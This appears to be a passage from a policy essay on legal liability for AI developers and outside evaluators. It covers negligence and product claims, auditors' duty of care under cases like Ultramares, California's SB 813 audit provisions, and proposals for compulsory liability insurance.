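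The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer agency had enforced the law. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know the employer used it.

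The new state laws cover developers based on their revenue and the computing power behind their models, so a company can't avoid coverage by describing its product differently. Illinois will also require large developers to file a yearly statement and will publish a list of those that have done so. Anyone can then check the listed companies' websites for missing audit reports.

But a covered developer still has discretion, because it writes the framework that the auditor checks. The Attorneys General also can't rely on complaints, since the public knows even less about discarded test runs than job applicants know about hiring software. Each state could instead compare every large developer's framework, system card and audit report once a year, because there are few such developers. It could start with risks that the framework names but the system card omits.

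## Liability when a faulty evaluation is followed by harm

Fines go to the state, so a person injured because of a badly tested model usually has to sue for compensation. Suppose the developer that gave its model only twenty minutes to break into a network releases the model without safeguards. A criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is permanently injured because treatment comes too late. The patient could try to sue the developer, the outside evaluator that approved the test, or both.

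### Three kinds of claim

The most obvious claim is negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the state's general rule as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. American courts ask whether a practice was reasonable, not merely whether it was common, so a developer can't escape liability by showing that its rivals test just as badly. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that few tugs carried at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards for managing AI risk can carry legal weight for the same reason.

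A misrepresentation claim requires that someone relied on a false statement. A company that bought the model because the system card called it safe could use this claim, but the patient, who never read the card, could not. Even the buyer may have signed away its rights, since software companies routinely disclaim all liability in their contracts. Courts stopped allowing such disclaimers for physical products decades ago, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* recounts, but still allow them for software. A disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, who didn't sign the contract.

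In a product liability claim, the patient would argue that the model was defective or lacked proper warnings, and might not have to show that anyone was careless. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed. The European Union's revised rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. An evaluator doesn't make or sell the model, so this kind of claim would rarely apply to it.

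A California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, and the developer in this case would blame the criminal.

### Proving that a fair test would have changed the outcome

The patient can probably show that the twenty-minute test was careless. The harder task is to show that it made a difference. Developers are liable only if they omitted well-established precautions that the injured person can prove would have prevented the harm, according to Noema, a magazine. For a faulty evaluation, that means proving three things in a row:

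1. A fair test would have revealed the danger.
2. The developer would then have delayed the model or added safeguards.
3. The delay or the safeguards would have stopped this attack.

Suppose the first is 70% likely, the second is 80% likely if the first is true, and the third is 80% likely if the first two are. The chance that all three are true is

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.448

American civil courts normally require proof that a claim is more likely true than not. The patient loses because the steps together fall short of that standard, even though each is quite likely on its own. Juries don't usually multiply probabilities, but a good defence lawyer will attack whichever step looks weakest.

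A test plan written in advance can save a claim that would otherwise fail. If the developer had promised to add safeguards whenever a model passed a stated threshold, the second probability might rise to 95%, and the combined probability to 53%. This gives developers another reason to keep their plans vague. Courts should be suspicious of a developer that says its own threshold wouldn't have changed its decision.

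The third step may be the hardest to prove as more models become capable of serious hacking. The developer can argue that the criminal would have used a rival's model, perhaps one that anyone can download. The patient would need evidence of what the rival models could do on the day of the attack.

An evaluator has an even better defence, because it can argue that the developer would have ignored its warning. This argument is stronger if nobody had agreed that the evaluator's findings would affect the release, as with METR's early tests. Perversely, the less influence an evaluator has, the safer it is from a lawsuit. Agreeing that a certain finding will delay the release makes the evaluation more useful but exposes the evaluator to more claims.

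It also seems unfair that a developer can benefit from not running the test that would have settled the matter. Europe's new product rules partly fix this by having courts presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. American legislators could go further and have courts presume that a fair test would have revealed the danger whenever a large developer skipped a test it had promised or destroyed the logs. The developer could still try to prove otherwise, and it is much better placed than a hospital patient to show what a fair test would have found.

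### What auditors owe to strangers

To hold an evaluator liable for negligence, an injured person has to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. Accountants have litigated this question for nearly a century and have mostly won.

In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of Fred Stern, a rubber importer. The accounts showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to banks and other lenders, though not which ones. One lender, Ultramares, relied on a copy and lost its money when Stern collapsed. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for Touche's negligence.

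New York's highest court threw out that award in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court sent a separate fraud claim back for trial, because an audit can be so careless that a jury may infer the auditor didn't believe its own report.

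Later courts have disagreed about how far an auditor's duty of care extends beyond its client. New York still requires something close to a direct relationship between the auditor and the person who relied on its work. Many states extend the duty to a limited group whom the auditor knew its client meant to influence. In 1983, New Jersey's highest court extended it to everyone whose reliance was foreseeable, but the state's legislature later narrowed the rule. California's Supreme Court chose a fairly narrow rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), a case brought by investors in the failed Osborne Computer. The court reasoned that the client controls the accounts, that an auditor's liability could far exceed its fault, and that investors can do their own checks or pay for a separate report.

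That last reason doesn't apply to the hospital patient, who couldn't have checked the model or negotiated with anyone. This is the best argument for extending the duty to AI auditors. Some precedent also supports it, since courts have been more generous to plaintiffs when a careless approval leads to physical injury. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware allowed a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. Two years later, a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

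Cardozo's fear of open-ended liability is a serious objection, however. More than a billion people use AI, so one mistaken report could lead to claims from millions of strangers. AI evaluators also lack settled professional standards, and after an attack, the test that would have revealed the danger always looks obvious. An evaluator afraid of lawsuits might narrow its questions and hedge its conclusions until its reports were useless, or stop testing the most dangerous models. Because so few people can do this work, that loss would outweigh the benefits of liability.

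Cristian Trout (2024), who has since joined a start-up that sells AI insurance, proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for AI disasters, largely because developers can prevent them at the lowest cost. Victims would then have one clear defendant with far more money than an evaluator. But if exclusive liability also shielded outside evaluators, a paid auditor that approved a model without running the tests would owe the victims nothing.

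An auditor that is paid for an assurance meant for the public should owe a duty to people who suffer physical injury or property damage, but only on the questions it claimed to have answered. Lenders and investors should have a claim only if the auditor knew it was writing for them. Unpaid researchers should be liable only for deception or recklessness, since a wider rule would punish people who are helping the public.

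### When the evaluator can't pay

Even a clear duty won't make an evaluator careful if the evaluator has little to lose. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its debts "judgment-proof". In one hypothetical case, a careless evaluation adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $200 million, but the evaluator has only $5 million in assets to pay for the damage.

Added expected harm = 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million

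Evaluator's expected loss = 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000

Another $100,000 of testing would remove the added risk. Society would gain $1.9 million, but the evaluator would spend $100,000 to save at most $50,000. For liability alone to justify the extra testing, the evaluator would need at least $10 million to lose, even if victims always won. If they won one case in four, the evaluator's expected loss would fall to $12,500, and it would need at least $40 million in assets.

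Legislators shouldn't rely on lawsuits to keep small evaluators careful, though an evaluator may still do the testing out of conscience, concern for its reputation or fear of losing its licence.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken an evaluator's incentive to test carefully. Suppose the evaluator buys $25 million of cover. If the insurer can see how thorough the testing is, it should charge a careless evaluator up to $250,000 more (1% of $25 million), and the extra testing more than pays for itself. But if the insurer charges everyone the same, the evaluator saves nothing on premiums by being careful. Victims often settle for whatever the policy will pay, in which case the evaluator loses only its deductible, the part of a claim it must cover itself. With a deductible of $100,000, its expected loss drops from $50,000 to $1,000.

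Many professionals also cap their liability by contract at the size of their fee. With a fee of $450,000, the developer could recover at most $450,000, and the evaluator's expected loss on the developer's claim would be $4,500. The cap doesn't bind injured third parties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) supports wide freedom for companies to divide liability among themselves by contract, but makes an exception for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to bargain.

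An indemnity goes further: the developer promises to pay claims against the evaluator. This can lead to better testing, even though it protects careless evaluators. A developer worth $10 billion could pay the whole $200 million, so if it expects victims to win, it has good reason to spend $100,000 on testing to avoid a $2 million expected loss. The developer also decides whether to release the model.

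An evaluator that relies on a developer to cover its liability has one more reason to stay on good terms with that developer. The Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that an accountant isn't independent if a client indemnifies it against the accountant's own negligence. For unpaid evaluators such as METR, an indemnity is reasonable if it excludes fraud and recklessness and the developer can't withdraw it over an unwelcome report. Paid auditors should buy insurance, and whoever licenses them should set the minimum coverage.

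### Should an audit protect the developer?

A developer may argue in court that an independent auditor's approval of its model shows it was careful. California's legislature considered three very different answers to that argument while debating SB 813, a bill on independent verification organizations.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of the certificate or audit | What the patient would have to do |
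|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Prove intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care | Produce evidence against the presumption, then prove the case |
| Enacted in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Prove the case in the usual way, with the audit as one piece of evidence |

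The first version of the bill would have protected developers and anyone who used a certified model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover anything from the company or the developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because an accident could count as intentional misconduct if they had known about the danger.

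The second version, apparently a compromise, would have changed less than it seemed to. A person who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and any contrary evidence the court accepted could have overcome the presumption. It might mainly have discouraged victims from suing and lowered the value of settlements.

Supporters of legal protection argue that developers won't volunteer for audits without a reward. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the bill and at first hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, so it had an interest in making certificates valuable. The argument is still somewhat persuasive, because a voluntary audit can produce embarrassing documents that a victim's lawyers may later use. A group of academics and civil society experts also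 supported the original bill, saying independent experts could update safety standards faster than government agencies.

Critics of the bill warned that certifiers would compete on leniency and that certified developers would do only the minimum needed to keep their certificates. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who bring such cases, pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A rigorous audit would therefore help a developer in court without a special law, and a developer with a poor audit wouldn't deserve that help.

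The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the summer 2026 amendments that introduced the wording that became law. The law firm writing on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the patient's case. If the auditor warned that twenty minutes was too short and the developer released the model anyway, the patient's lawyers would want the jury to read the report.

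The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the wording for different reasons. It fears that companies will feel forced to buy audits that the law calls voluntary, in case a court later asks why they had none. It also complains that the law mentions audits against standards "identified" under it without explaining how to identify them. The second complaint is fair, and the state should publish a list of these standards.

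The Alliance wanted the law to say that going without an audit can't by itself establish negligence. That would be reasonable for a small company, or if no competent auditor was available. But GovBuddy's text of the law already rules out liability based solely on failing to meet one of the standards. A jury should be free to consider that a company with billions in revenue declined a $100,000 audit before releasing a dangerous model.

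The enacted wording is the best of the three. An audit is good evidence of care if the developer didn't choose the auditor, the auditor had full access, and the tests covered both the version on sale and the danger that caused the harm. A two-year-old audit of a different model is almost worthless. A judge or jury can tell these audits apart, whereas an automatic shield from liability would treat them alike. Other states may be more generous to developers. Connecticut's pilot scheme will let certificates help companies in court without fully protecting them, according to Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

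### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, would have the government require developers to carry liability insurance instead of offering them legal protection in exchange for audits. Insurers would take over from auditors in checking developers. Unlike an auditor hoping for repeat business, an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims.

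The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers have enough money. Each insurer would examine the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and set a price based on factors such as the model's evaluation results, the computing power behind it and how widely the developer sells it. A developer that refused to open its records would pay more. The policy would last a year, and a major change, such as a new training run or a decision to let anyone download the model, would require a new assessment. The developer would remain fully liable throughout.

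Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an encouraging precedent. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that the system still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they care about the UL mark. That reason is weaker for AI, because much of the danger falls on people who never bought it.

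Very large losses are the plan's clearest weakness. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300 million, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Suppose a developer creates a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but insurers liable for at most $300 million would expect to lose only $300,000 a year, so the premium would reflect 0.3% of the expected harm.

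Weil accepts that insurers, like anyone else, would be unable to pay the full damages from such a disaster, and he keeps public oversight for those risks. He also suggests making every leading developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give rivals a reason to watch one another. It would also make more money available for each claim, but developers can't monitor rivals' work without access to it, so the rule would need to come with inspections.

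Weil also proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses, based on the disaster that might have happened. American constitutional law makes this difficult, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A near miss that did $1 million of damage would therefore support an award of only several million, even if it nearly became a catastrophe.

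Insurers' lack of expertise is a more manageable problem. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurers struggled with cyberattacks. Insurers had poor data, relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set prices mostly by a company's size and industry, so customers gained little from better security. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. After an attack, some of the lawyers insurers supplied didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case victims used the information in court.

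In his reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) points out that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on certain basic protections. He also cites nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor. That turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. The example is impressive, but reactor designs change far more slowly than AI models. Even so, insurers don't need to become experts if they can hire METR or Apollo. The evaluator would then answer to a client that loses money when the evaluation is wrong, which may be the most valuable part of Weil's plan.

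Schwarcz and Wolff also worry about price competition. Cyber insurers kept their checks light partly because customers would otherwise have gone to a less demanding rival. Weil expects insurers that charge too little to suffer losses, but when the insured events are rare, those losses may come too late to deter underpricing. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $300 million loss. A fair premium, ignoring costs and profit, is $6 million. A rival that does fewer checks and charges $3 million wins the business. It has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of going ten years without a claim, and its managers could collect bonuses on the underpriced policy throughout that time.

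A regulator could stop this by rejecting premiums that are too low, but it would need to know how dangerous the model is. That weakens Weil's claim that the government could supervise insurers without expertise in AI. A simpler safeguard is to require every insurer to carry out a minimum inspection, including a test by an evaluator the developer didn't choose, so that insurers can't win customers by skipping it.

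An insurance mandate also works only if insurers are willing to sell the cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such fears about AI will prove exaggerated, since cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now worth $16.5 billion a year in the United States. But if a law required $1 billion of cover next year and nobody sold it, the law would unintentionally ban new models. A developer might instead insure itself through a subsidiary, which Trout warns would be no real check on its parent. Legislators should prohibit such self-insurance and raise the minimum cover in steps as the market grows.

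If insurers still won't sell enough cover, Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or that the government make insurers pool the risk. A mutual would know the technology well and would lose money if a member were reckless. But it would have only a handful of members, all competing with each other to develop AI, so it might tolerate the risks they share. Its inspectors should answer to a board with a majority of outsiders.

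Compulsory insurance is worth having for losses that insurers can afford to pay. It would compensate an injured hospital patient even if the developer went bankrupt, and it would stop the company being tested from choosing its own evaluator. For the largest risks, premiums would be a poor guide to the danger, so developers shouldn't be allowed to substitute insurance for an assigned evaluator.
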